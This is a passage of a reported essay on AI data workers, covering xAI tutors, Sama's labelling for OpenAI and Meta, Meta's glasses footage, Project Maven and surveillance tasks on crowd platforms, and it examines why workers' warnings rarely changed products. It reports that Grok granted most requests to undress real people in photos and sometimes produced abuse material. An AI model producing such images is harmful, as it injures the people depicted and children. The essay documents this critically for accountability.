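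Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025) reports that xAI had instructed tutors to flag child abuse material and other illegal content in an internal system, so that the company could quarantine it and keep it out of future training data. More recently, tutors also had to report such cases directly to managers. The article adds that, according to staff, Grok had in some instances generated the material users asked for. Many tutors had signed agreements about disturbing content even for general projects, because explicit requests could turn up anywhere. Tutors therefore could not be sure of avoiding these requests by choosing a tamer project.

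The flagging system was a narrow safety check. A flag was meant to keep one picture or story out of the training data. It didn't change the version of Grok that people were already using, or by itself raise the question of whether Grok should accept such requests at all. To raise that question, someone would have had to count the flags and take the total to whoever set Grok's rules, and there is no public sign that anyone did. The instruction also covered only illegal content, so a tutor who saw Grok undress an adult may have had nothing to flag. It is also uncertain whether flagging kept illegal material out of training. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a proposed class action in California alleges xAI recycled Grok's abusive images into its training.

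xAI's record of reporting to outsiders was poor as well. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects companies' reports of such material in the US, said xAI had not filed a single one for 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported cases, as Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, points out. The centre received 67,000 reports involving generative AI that year, and more than 440,000 in the first half of 2025. A zero for 2024 can't tell anyone what xAI did with flags from 2025, when the waiver went out and the advice on skipping changed. It does suggest that the company had not made a habit of passing such cases on.

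Some tutors left, including one who told Business Insider that they had quit over the amount of upsetting material. When tutors quit or skip tasks, the work is left to people who mind it less.

### Five hundred dismissals

On 12 September 2025, nine days before Business Insider's story, xAI dismissed about 500 tutors, a third of the team. It had already deactivated the accounts of at least nine senior people who managed them, so a tutor with something to report may not have known which manager to tell. The Substack writer theprattperspective reports in *Grok AI* that xAI told tutors on the Thursday to stop work and take tests, then sent the layoff emails on the Friday night. The tests covered subjects including coding, medicine, red-teaming and content safety. xAI posted on X that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, and safety was one of the fields it was hiring for.

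Nothing ties these layoffs to complaints about sexual content. xAI let generalists go and said it wanted specialists, a plausible business decision. The layoffs still show that working directly for the client gave tutors little security. Tutors were paid until their contracts ended or until 30 November, but they lost access to colleagues and internal channels the night they were laid off. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), the human data team still had hundreds of experts in June 2026 and was getting its second new head in about nine months.

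### What safety staff warned about

None of the tutors' reported flags was a warning that Grok would undress people on X on a vast scale. Safety staff at X came closest to giving that warning. Siddiqui and colleagues, citing two people, report that the staff repeatedly told management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. The article doesn't date these warnings. X typically found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which wouldn't include a picture that Grok had just altered.

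Safety was the job of X's safety staff, so nobody could tell them to stick to labelling, but they found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Its task was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, so it may not have dealt with sexual images at all. Much of the remaining responsibility lay with a small group of senior leaders, three of whom announced in early December that they were leaving. A tutor on an hourly wage would probably have found it at least as hard to reach the right person.

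Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him for raising safety concerns in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give to its leadership, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He later testified at a New York City Council hearing, as Kang reports in *xAI Safety* (2026). His warnings included the risk that Grok could spread discrimination or information tied to weapons, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). The case is therefore not evidence that anyone inside xAI predicted the sexualised images. If Kim's account is true, though, even an engineer at xAI could not safely raise a concern with its leadership.

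Musk's companies could also have learned of the problem from users, who complained publicly that Grok was undressing photographs of real women. One such post, in June 2025, drew more than 27 million views. In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, making them available to anyone with an account. By then at least one person on the image work had repeatedly seen Grok grant such requests, though it isn't known whether that person told a manager. Since the complaint had already been public for six months, one more report from a tutor seems unlikely to have stopped the release.

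### The images and the replies

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimates that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, or about three every second, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualised" is a wide category, and much of what Grok produced in those weeks showed women in tiny bikinis rather than naked, so the total is not a count of illegal images.

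Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That could be true even if the estimate is right, because a picture can sexualise a child who isn't naked. He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produces something unexpected, xAI fixes the bug immediately. This is harder to reconcile with the account of the image worker, who estimated that asking the chatbot to undress someone, which is not hacking, worked nine times out of ten.

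X's safety account held users responsible and threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). xAI took the same position in July 2026, when it brought its first lawsuit of this kind, against a user in South Carolina whom it accuses of making child abuse images with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Users who do this are to blame, but a company that sees the images purely as its users' wrongdoing has little use for a tutor's report that Grok complies with such requests, because the report describes a fault in the product. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Washington Post's detailed questions.

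X and xAI changed course after the pictures caused an outcry. They limited image generation to paying accounts, which critics described as charging for the abuse. X then said it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing wherever such content is illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that US users could still make such pictures in the app. xAI also began recruiting for its safety team. Grok's average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period of December. The publicity may not explain all of that rise, but gaining users during the scandal gave xAI less reason to regret ignoring the warnings.

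### The investigations

The tutors' accounts appeared in Business Insider 14 weeks before the wave of images began. In the same article, outside experts warned that a chatbot that allows nudity needs very strong measures to keep children out of it. California's attorney general, the European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened their investigations only after the images had spread. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general also wrote to xAI to demand action, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. In fairness to the regulators, when the tutors described what users asked for and what Grok sometimes produced, X did not yet have the editing tools that made the problem so large.

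Ofcom has not yet ruled on whether X met its legal duties, but it moved to the decision phase in October 2026, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It will concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles complaints, since X has changed its systems to keep pornography from users who haven't verified their age. Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. Reuters found that Grok was still sexualising people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to the same article. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

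xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also faces private lawsuits. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that a class action against it and another AI company, Stability AI, expanded in July 2026. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* describes another lawsuit, in which victims of child sexual abuse accuse xAI of training Grok on real images and videos of that abuse. If that case reaches the exchange of evidence, the tutors' flags could become important in showing what the company knew and when.

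The European Commission's case was still open on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. EU law already required X to identify and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in those reports, whether as part of X or as a related system. If so, the reports needed figures like the image worker's estimate that Grok granted nine in ten undressing requests. There is no sign that anyone preparing them asked a tutor for such an estimate.

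## Sama in Nairobi and its work for OpenAI and Meta

xAI's tutors worked for the client directly, and their warnings still changed very little. Sama was a more ordinary employer of raters, a San Francisco vendor with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India who labelled data for Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. But in 2022 it did something vendors rarely do and refused to go on working for a client, OpenAI. Sama's work for Meta drew two further objections, both from the workers. Moderators in Nairobi tried to strike and later sued, and annotators told newspapers about the videos they had to watch.

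Sama advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company, with some justification. A randomised trial by MIT found that people who got Sama's training and access to its jobs were more likely to be employed and earned more, according to a company announcement in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*. But Fairwork, an Oxford project that scores firms on working conditions, gave Sama 5 out of 10, according to the encyclopedia article *Sama (company)*. Fairwork (2025) says it publishes these scores so that clients and investors can see which firms fall short. Because Sama had a reputation to protect, it should have been more willing than most vendors to listen to its raters.

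### Labels for a safety filter

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, tended to produce violent, sexist and racist remarks because OpenAI had trained it on vast amounts of internet text. OpenAI wanted a second model to filter such text out of ChatGPT's answers and the training data of later models. To train this filter, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages to label in November 2021, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. The fullest account of this work is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

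OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers were split into three teams, one each for material on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but did not say which jobs paid the higher figure. It also said that the $12.50 had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors as well as wages.

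Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Sama's figure allows nearly eight minutes per passage, and the workers' figures allow two to four. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which take at least four minutes to read, so on the workers' account they could not have read the longest ones properly without rushing others. All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time.

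OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that workers "could opt out of any work without penalization". That right would be far better than anything GlobalLogic offered, but OpenAI called it a "previous understanding" and left pay and mental health care to Sama. The pay structure also makes the promise hard to believe. The most junior labellers had a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. If they had moved to milder work, they would presumably have lost the bonus, or 29% of the two combined, even if Sama did nothing to punish them for opting out.

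Workers could flag at least questions about the labels. In March 2022, one worker read a story in which a rape victim later seems to take part willingly, and asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document recording her question shows no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Clients should most want this kind of question about how to apply the guidelines, since a wrong answer could have affected every similar passage.

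### The image pilot

In February 2022 Sama started a separate pilot for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document, some were labelled "C4", OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Others showed rape, bestiality, sexual slavery or graphic deaths and injuries. OpenAI didn't say what it wanted the images for, only that labelling harmful images was necessary to make its tools safer.

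Within weeks Sama had cancelled the pilot and all its other work for OpenAI. It said the agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering "some illegal categories" only after work began. Sama's East Africa team then raised concerns with executives, who ended the pilot immediately. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never intended to collect child abuse images, had told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt, and had not opened the files.

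OpenAI first confirmed that the 1,400 images it received included C4 content, but later said it could not confirm this because it hadn't looked. It may have based the first statement on the categories in the paperwork. The additional instructions would show whether OpenAI's or Sama's account is right, but Perrigo doesn't quote them. Both companies agree that nobody should have collected such images and that Sama raised the problem.

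By Sama's account, this was close to a textbook case of flagging. People near the work recognised the harm and told someone with the power to stop it, who did. It isn't clear whether "the East Africa team" means the people who collected the images or their managers. Sama also dismissed the staff who had dealt with OpenAI, saying they hadn't put the request through the proper channels. Those staff had accepted the work, so, unusually, they were punished for complying. The flag came too late to prevent the collection, since the sample had already gone to OpenAI.

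Sama's managers gave the workers another reason for the break. Four employees said they were told that TIME's investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on 14 February, had prompted the decision. Three days after publication, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." The two reasons are compatible. The illegal images explain why Sama dropped the pilot, but they explain less well why it also dropped the text labelling, which was unpleasant but had been running for months. Sama had good reason to end both after the news coverage of how it had traumatised its moderators.

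### Who paid for the refusal

Sama gave up little money. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, so Sama lost roughly $50,000 of the agreed $200,000. Sama's contract to moderate Facebook was worth $3.9 million in 2022 alone, nearly 80 times that loss.

The workers had more at stake. Most moved to lower-paying projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. If all 36 had lost $70 a month for the remaining eight months of the contracts, the total would have been about $20,000, a large sum for such low-paid workers. One worker recalled how they answered managers who said Sama no longer wanted to expose them to dangerous content: "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

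Sama should not necessarily have kept the contracts. One of the labellers described the reading as torture, and people may hold on to a harmful job because the alternatives are worse. But Sama could have ended the work and kept paying the bonus until November, which by the estimate above would have cost about as much as 1,600 hours of labelling at OpenAI's rate. Annotators at DataWorks, the university firm, halted a project on full pay, which shows that a pause need not reduce workers' wages.

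The public gained very little from the refusal and might even have lost something. The text labels were meant for a filter that protects users, so ChatGPT would have been less safe if a vendor had blocked them. Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022, and OpenAI confirmed that the resulting detector went into ChatGPT, which came out that November. OpenAI evidently had enough labels by then, either from Sama alone or from others as well.

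It is not publicly known whether the rest of the work went to another vendor. OpenAI doesn't name its contractors, and Perrigo could not establish whether other firms had worked on the project alongside Sama. OpenAI later had alternatives, including Scale AI, the owner of Remotasks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was a Scale customer and was phasing out that work in June 2025. This doesn't show that Scale took over any of Sama's work.

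OpenAI said it didn't need the child abuse images. If that is true, Sama's refusal didn't change a product, though it was still very valuable because it prevented further copies of illegal material from being shared.

### Facebook's moderators

Meta hired Sama in 2017 to label data for its AI. *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023) reports that within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating some of the worst material on Meta's platforms, including beheadings and child abuse. TIME's February 2022 investigation found that moderators were paid as little as $1.50 an hour to watch videos of executions and rapes.

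Daniel Motaung, a moderator from South Africa, tried in 2019 to organise colleagues to strike for better pay and conditions. Sama dismissed him, and the effort failed. According to TIME, Sama said it dismissed him because he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. That reason, more than the timing, ties the dismissal to the collective action and to the fear of losing a client. Sama denied wrongdoing.

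Motaung objected to the conditions of the work. Nothing suggests that he wanted Facebook to leave violent posts up, though a long strike might well have had that effect, since the Nairobi teams covered Ethiopia during a civil war. Moderators protect the public, so if they stop work, users may be the first to suffer. But a traumatised moderator with only seconds to review each post will also miss things, much as Ed Stackhouse had argued about rushed raters at Appen.

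In March 2022 Motaung's lawyers sent Sama a letter with twelve demands and threatened to sue, according to *Sama (company)*. He then sued both Sama and Meta for violating the Kenyan constitution. On 10 January 2023, with the case pending, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content altogether. About 200 people were to lose their jobs, including some from other countries who would also lose their work permits.

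Sama blamed "the current economic climate" and said it wanted to concentrate on computer vision, labelling pictures and video so that AI systems can interpret them. Meta said it respected Sama's decision. But Cori Crider of Foxglove, a legal group that supported Motaung, said in TIME's *Sama and Meta are co-defendants in a Kenyan lawsuit* that Meta had cancelled the contract just as moderators were organising, and had moved the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg vendor where basic pay was about half of Sama's. Neither Meta nor Majorel answered questions about this at the time.

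Foxglove was a party to the dispute, and the sequence of events can't show who ended the contract or why. Sama had dropped OpenAI a year earlier and had received bad press since, so its own account is plausible. Whoever made the decision, Meta promised "no impact on our ability to review content". For Meta, then, 200 experienced moderators were replaceable within about ten weeks. The moderators received severance pay and the offer of a year's "well-being support".

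More than 180 of the laid-off Sama workers went to court in 2023, arguing that the redundancies were unlawful and that Majorel had refused to consider hiring them because they had worked for Sama. That June, a labour court judge made an interim finding that Meta was their real employer and Sama merely its agent. If the ruling stands, it would make it much harder for companies to say that someone else is responsible when raters complain, as Google and Hitachi were each able to do.

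### Whether Meta can be sued in Kenya

Meta argued in each of the Kenyan cases that it was not registered in Kenya and did not trade there, so Kenyan courts had no power over it. The labour court rejected this argument in Motaung's case in February 2023. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals and let both the Motaung and redundancy cases proceed. These rulings concern whether a Kenyan court may hear the claims and don't establish that Meta mistreated anyone.

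A third case shows that moderators' work can matter to the public long after they lose their jobs. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, say that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was murdered in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post that incited people against him. Meta wanted the case to go to a US court, as Facebook's terms of service require. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court in Nairobi kept the case because moderators there were reviewing Facebook posts when the petitioners filed in December 2022.

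Meta told the court that Sama had stopped the work three months after the petition. This did not help Meta, because the court looked at the date of filing, but a future petitioner might fare worse. If a court's power over a client depends on the client having reviewers in the country, the client can reduce its legal exposure by moving them elsewhere. The Kenyan government also wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that it has effectively sided with Meta.

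In Ethiopia, Meta had invited local organisations into a "trusted partner" programme to report dangerous posts. Some of these partners said the company was complacent about their reports, and one recalled Facebook staff saying they were not "arbiters of truth". The partners knew the country well, had a recognised channel for reporting, and couldn't be fired from a moderation job for speaking up. If even their reports achieved little, fear of reprisal can't fully explain why warnings fail.

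None of these disputes had clearly ended by late 2026. On 12 November the High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence in the Ethiopian case. HapaKenya (2026) put the compensation sought in the labour cases at more than $1.6 billion. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators are separately suing Meta and Sama's Kenyan subsidiary for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. One of them accuses the companies of intimidating staff and dismissing people who did not comply. Distill Intelligence lists a headline about a labour court ruling for 187 former moderators. It may refer to one of the interim orders, because Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, still treated Meta's responsibility as unresolved on 17 November.

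Motaung tried to organise a strike seven years ago. So far, the courts have mainly established that he and his colleagues may have their case heard.

### What the glasses recorded

When Sama stopped doing content moderation in 2023, it said it was leaving all work with sensitive content. Computer vision probably seemed safer, but that work came to include footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant. Sama's annotators in Nairobi labelled some of the footage to help the assistant recognise what it sees.

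In late February 2026, several Sama annotators told two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, that they had watched people undress, use the toilet and have sex, and had seen bank details. One said of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." Business Standard (2026) adds that Sama banned personal devices in the office to prevent leaks, so annotators could not easily prove what they had seen.

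A vendor can therefore refuse a whole category of work and still end up with the same material, even if nobody uploads anything forbidden. People wore the glasses into bathrooms and bedrooms, and an annotator could not have known to expect such footage from the word "annotation" in a contract or from a policy against moderation.

PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) reports that the annotators also told the Swedish newspapers they felt unable to refuse assignments. One said they were supposed to do the work without questioning it, and that anyone who started asking questions would be gone. This is the workers' own view of the risk, and there is no list of people Sama dismissed for asking. But the belief alone undermines objection as a safety check, because a person who expects to lose the job over a question won't ask it.

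Skipping a video would have done little to protect the person filmed in the bathroom in any case. Part of the harm was that a stranger was watching, whereas a dangerous chatbot answer does its harm later, when a user reads it. If one annotator skipped the video, it would have gone to another stranger, and the recording would have stayed on Meta's servers. Protecting the person required changing what Meta collected and whom it told, and an annotator could influence that only by getting the attention of Meta or the public.

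Meta's position is that users knew, or could have known, that their data might be reviewed. Its terms say that it may in some cases review interactions with its AI. It told Fortune that many other companies do the same, and that it filters the data to remove identifying information. According to Fortune (2026), the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. But users can agree to share data without understanding that a person in Nairobi may watch the video, and people who walk past someone wearing the glasses have not agreed to share anything.

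Soon after the disclosure, in March, US customers sued Meta in a federal court in California, citing the Swedish reports. They allege that Meta sold the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while contractors viewed the recordings, and that some workers saw recognisable faces despite the promised filtering. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs widened the proposed class action on 31 August to include bystanders. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, and British regulators also made inquiries.

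There is no public evidence that Meta has stopped using people to review such footage. But buyers of the glasses are now much more likely to know about it, because a few annotators talked to journalists.

### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta paused its work with Sama in March 2026 and ended the contract less than two months after the Swedish reports. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the cancelled programme. Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026) reports that the workers had six days' notice. Kenyan law entitled them to at least 15 days' severance pay for each year worked, according to Tech-ish, so someone with two years at Sama could count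 on about a month's wages.

Meta told the BBC that it had dropped Sama because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had consistently met its clients' operational, security and quality standards. According to the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, a Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta ended the contract because staff had spoken out, and Meta's statement did not address the allegation.

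The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* concludes that workers like these lose their jobs when they talk. The order of events fits that explanation, but it also fits several others. Meta might have found that Sama handled private footage badly. It might have wanted to drop a vendor under official inquiry, a speculation HapaKenya reports. Or it might have planned to leave before February. Telling these apart would require knowing which standards Sama had failed to meet and whether Meta had complained about them before the newspapers contacted it.

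Whether Meta's explanation conflicts with the workers' allegation also depends on what "standards" means. If the standards include keeping the client's work confidential, the interviews were a breach, and both accounts could describe the same event. If they are about data quality, the accounts are incompatible. Meta has not said which it meant.

Other annotators will probably draw their own conclusions without waiting for the evidence. Suppose an annotator at another vendor thinks talking to a journalist has only a one in five chance of ending the vendor's contract. If 1,108 jobs depend on that contract, the expected loss is about 220 jobs, nearly all held by people who had no say in the decision. An annotator who isn't afraid for their own job might still keep quiet to protect their colleagues.

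### What the three objections achieved

Sama's refusal of OpenAI was the most complete of the three, since it ended the whole client relationship within weeks, but it had the least visible effect on a product. OpenAI still got its filter and released ChatGPT with it. The public learned about the illegal images only when TIME published internal documents eleven months after the refusal. Until then, a regulator or another vendor could not have learned anything from the refusal.

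Motaung's attempt to strike failed outright, but it led to court rulings that could eventually make Meta accountable for what its vendors do. The annotators who described the glasses footage had the least power of anyone involved, but they informed the public fastest because a disclosure needs only a few people. Their complaint was also easier to publicize than many raters' would be, because anyone can understand what is wrong with a stranger watching them undress. A labeller who thinks a filter defines sexual violence wrongly would have a much harder time interesting a newspaper.

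Sama also treated its larger client differently. It dropped OpenAI at a cost of about $50,000, but there is no public sign that it objected to the intimate footage from Meta. Meta's work supported a large part of Sama's Nairobi office, and when Meta left, Sama tried to win the work back. Perhaps its executives considered the footage lawful and adequately filtered, and so had less reason to refuse it than they had with OpenAI's work in 2022.

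In all three episodes workers lost income, whether or not they had objected. The OpenAI labellers lost bonuses or jobs because their employer refused. About 200 moderators lost their jobs while a former colleague was suing. Later, 1,108 people lost theirs after some of them had talked to the press. The reasons differ and some are in dispute, but no client or vendor in these cases arranged for the workers to be paid while the problem was being resolved.

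### Sama's liquidation

On 9 November 2026, TIME reported that Sama was closing down and selling its assets. The company gave the lawsuits as the reason in a letter to its creditors (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

The lawsuits were a heavy burden, since claims of more than $1.6 billion would deter investors even if the courts awarded a small fraction. But Sama had also lost Meta's work seven months earlier. Distill Intelligence puts Sama's workforce at 4,000 to 5,000, so the April redundancies alone may have affected about a quarter of its staff. A company in that position could have failed even without the lawsuits. Sama's explanation also puts the blame on its former workers and their lawyers, which is a reason to treat it with some caution, though not to dismiss it.

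Other vendors could draw opposite lessons from Sama's case. They could conclude that mistreating moderators can eventually ruin a company, and so give them proper care and a way to object. Or they could avoid hiring people in countries where they can sue, or make them sign stricter agreements first, which is cheaper in the short run. Clients could encourage better treatment by paying for better conditions, but Meta was able to leave in April while Sama was still dealing with claims from work that had ended in 2023.

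The liquidation makes Meta's responsibility a much more urgent question for the moderators. Ngugi reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that has investigated the industry, is calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, and objects that workers now have to pursue a contractor while the client benefits. Sama is now selling its assets, and the workers may have to compete with its other creditors for the proceeds. If the Kenyan courts ultimately rule that only Sama was their employer, moderators who win their case might have nobody left to pay them.

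## Project Maven and annotators who were not told the purpose

Sama's annotators could see what was wrong with the footage from Meta's glasses. The people who labelled images for Google in the autumn of 2017 were looking at aerial views of buildings and trees, and nobody told them that the labels were for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Google's employees found out, and their protest persuaded the company to let the contract lapse.

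### The labels and the protest

The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that Google began the labelling shortly after it signed the deal with the military. In October 2017 it sent raw images and instructions to CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), a platform that paid people around the world to do very short tasks. The workers marked objects in the images so that Google's software could learn to tell them apart. Results came quickly over the next month as engineers improved the guidelines. The Pentagon wanted its officials to be able to click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

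Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or that the military was involved. He said clients could show their names, but most stayed anonymous. A former worker said the platform usually gave some reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product. Such a reason can be true but useless to someone with an ethical objection. For example, "Draw boxes around vehicles to help machines recognise them" could describe either a military project or a driverless car project, and Figure Eight did similar labelling for driverless cars.

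Google's engineers learned about Maven from an internal blog post by a colleague, Liz Fong-Jones, according to the AI Now Institute. Many feared that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill. When the project became public in March 2018, Google told Fortune (2018) that the technology "flags images for human review" and was for non-offensive uses only. In April more than 3,100 employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to stop the work, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which was due to end in 2019 (TechSpot's *Low-paid workers unknowingly helped Google build controversial AI for military drones*). Several employees had quit by then. Google gave up a project that its internal documents forecast would grow to $250 million.

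The engineers could not have protested without knowing about the project, but they had other advantages that the labellers lacked. They were expensive to replace, they could read each other's posts, and their petition went straight to the chief executive. Even if Figure Eight had told its workers everything, they would have had to organise across Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States, on a platform where each person worked alone. Pleskow said in September 2018 that he knew of no discontent among the workers after the news came out. They may not have minded, but a worker who had drawn boxes around buildings a year earlier could not tell whether those boxes had gone to Maven, and Pleskow, as an account executive, may not have heard any complaints.

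Even the engineers' protest came too late to stop the labelling, which had begun five months before the public heard of the project. Google let the first phase continue to its end and did not promise to avoid military work. The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google.

### How small tasks hide their purpose

Eight years before Maven, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2009), in *Work the new digital sweatshops*, imagined Iran's government using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for tiny paid tasks, to have workers compare photographs of demonstrators with the faces of the country's 72 million citizens. Campbell (2009), in *The sinister powers of crowdsourcing*, describes what a worker would see: a face from a protest, five random photographs from the national ID card database, and a question about whether any of them match. The government could crop the protest out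 of the picture, so workers would see only six faces and have no reason to object.

Zittrain put the cost at $17,000 per protester, which seems too low for this design. Comparing one face with 72 million others, five at a time, takes 14.4 million tasks, or $144,000 at a penny each. At $17,000, each penny would have to pay for about 42 comparisons. A government could narrow the search by sex and rough age, but it would probably also want a second worker to check each match. Even at the higher price, it could afford to identify a few dozen organisers, but not a whole crowd.

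The same numbers show that one worker's refusal would achieve little. Only one of the 14.4 million tasks contains the protester's ID photograph, so someone who does 500 tasks has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of getting it. Almost everyone who takes part helps only by ruling out strangers.

Face matching can also be used to help people. According to Zittrain's blog, The Future of the Internet, a group called the Extraordinaries was inspired by his nightmare scenario to set up a project to help find missing people after the 2010 Haiti earthquake, with mixed success. A worker comparing two faces can't tell from the task whether a family or the secret police wants the answer.

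Something like Zittrain's example later happened in Russia, but the workers trained software to recognise people instead of doing the matching themselves. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) traced tasks on Toloka, a platform owned by the Dutch arm of the Russian internet company Yandex, to NTechLab and Tevian. Both firms supply software for Moscow's surveillance cameras, and the EU sanctioned both in July 2023 over the detention of protesters. Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh had done tasks for one or the other. One task paid $0.50 for five photographs of the worker's own face. The Bureau also described a task in which workers watched a man on a Moscow street and chose between "runs", "rides a bike" and "another action".

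Unlike the Maven labellers, Toloka's workers could often see which company had ordered a task. The name didn't help them much, because few people in India or Bangladesh would recognise NTechLab, and the platform told them little about the purpose of the work. One Indian worker became concerned only after reporters explained where his labels might have gone. A client's name therefore helps only workers who have time to look it up, and workers paid a few cents per task lose money while they search.

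The names did help the reporters. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) explains that workers had posted videos and screenshots of their tasks to help each other finish faster, with the client's name visible. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* adds that news headlines visible in some of the videos helped show that the tasks took place after the sanctions. The workers did not mean to disclose the project and did not know there was anything to disclose.

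Toloka replied that only its Russian subsidiary had a contract with the two firms, and that the volume of work during its move to a separate Russian platform was immaterial. Yandex's Russian arm confirmed in March 2024 that it was still working with NTechLab. Moscow's cameras helped police detain at least 19 people over commemorations of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to the Russian rights group OVD-Info. Nobody can say how much any Toloka task contributed to those detentions, which is part of why such work is hard to refuse.

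### Somali recordings and desert footpaths

The best documented recent case concerns Appen, the vendor that fired and then reinstated six of Google's raters in 2023. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes military contracts worth $17 million that Appen held between 2005 and 2020, mostly for language data. One, worth $145,000, was for a secretive Air Force unit that equips the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications. Two others mention Somali, including one for a database of telephone conversations to train speech recognition.

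Ismail (a pseudonym) left Somalia as a child and transcribed Somali audio for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya between 2015 and 2018. The recordings were short and came in no order. One might be of someone in a market, and the next of someone worried about security in the city. Ismail and his friends asked each other what the work was for but never figured it out. US forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007 and have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there, according to the monitoring group Airwars. A Somali refugee might well have wanted a say in whether to help those forces.

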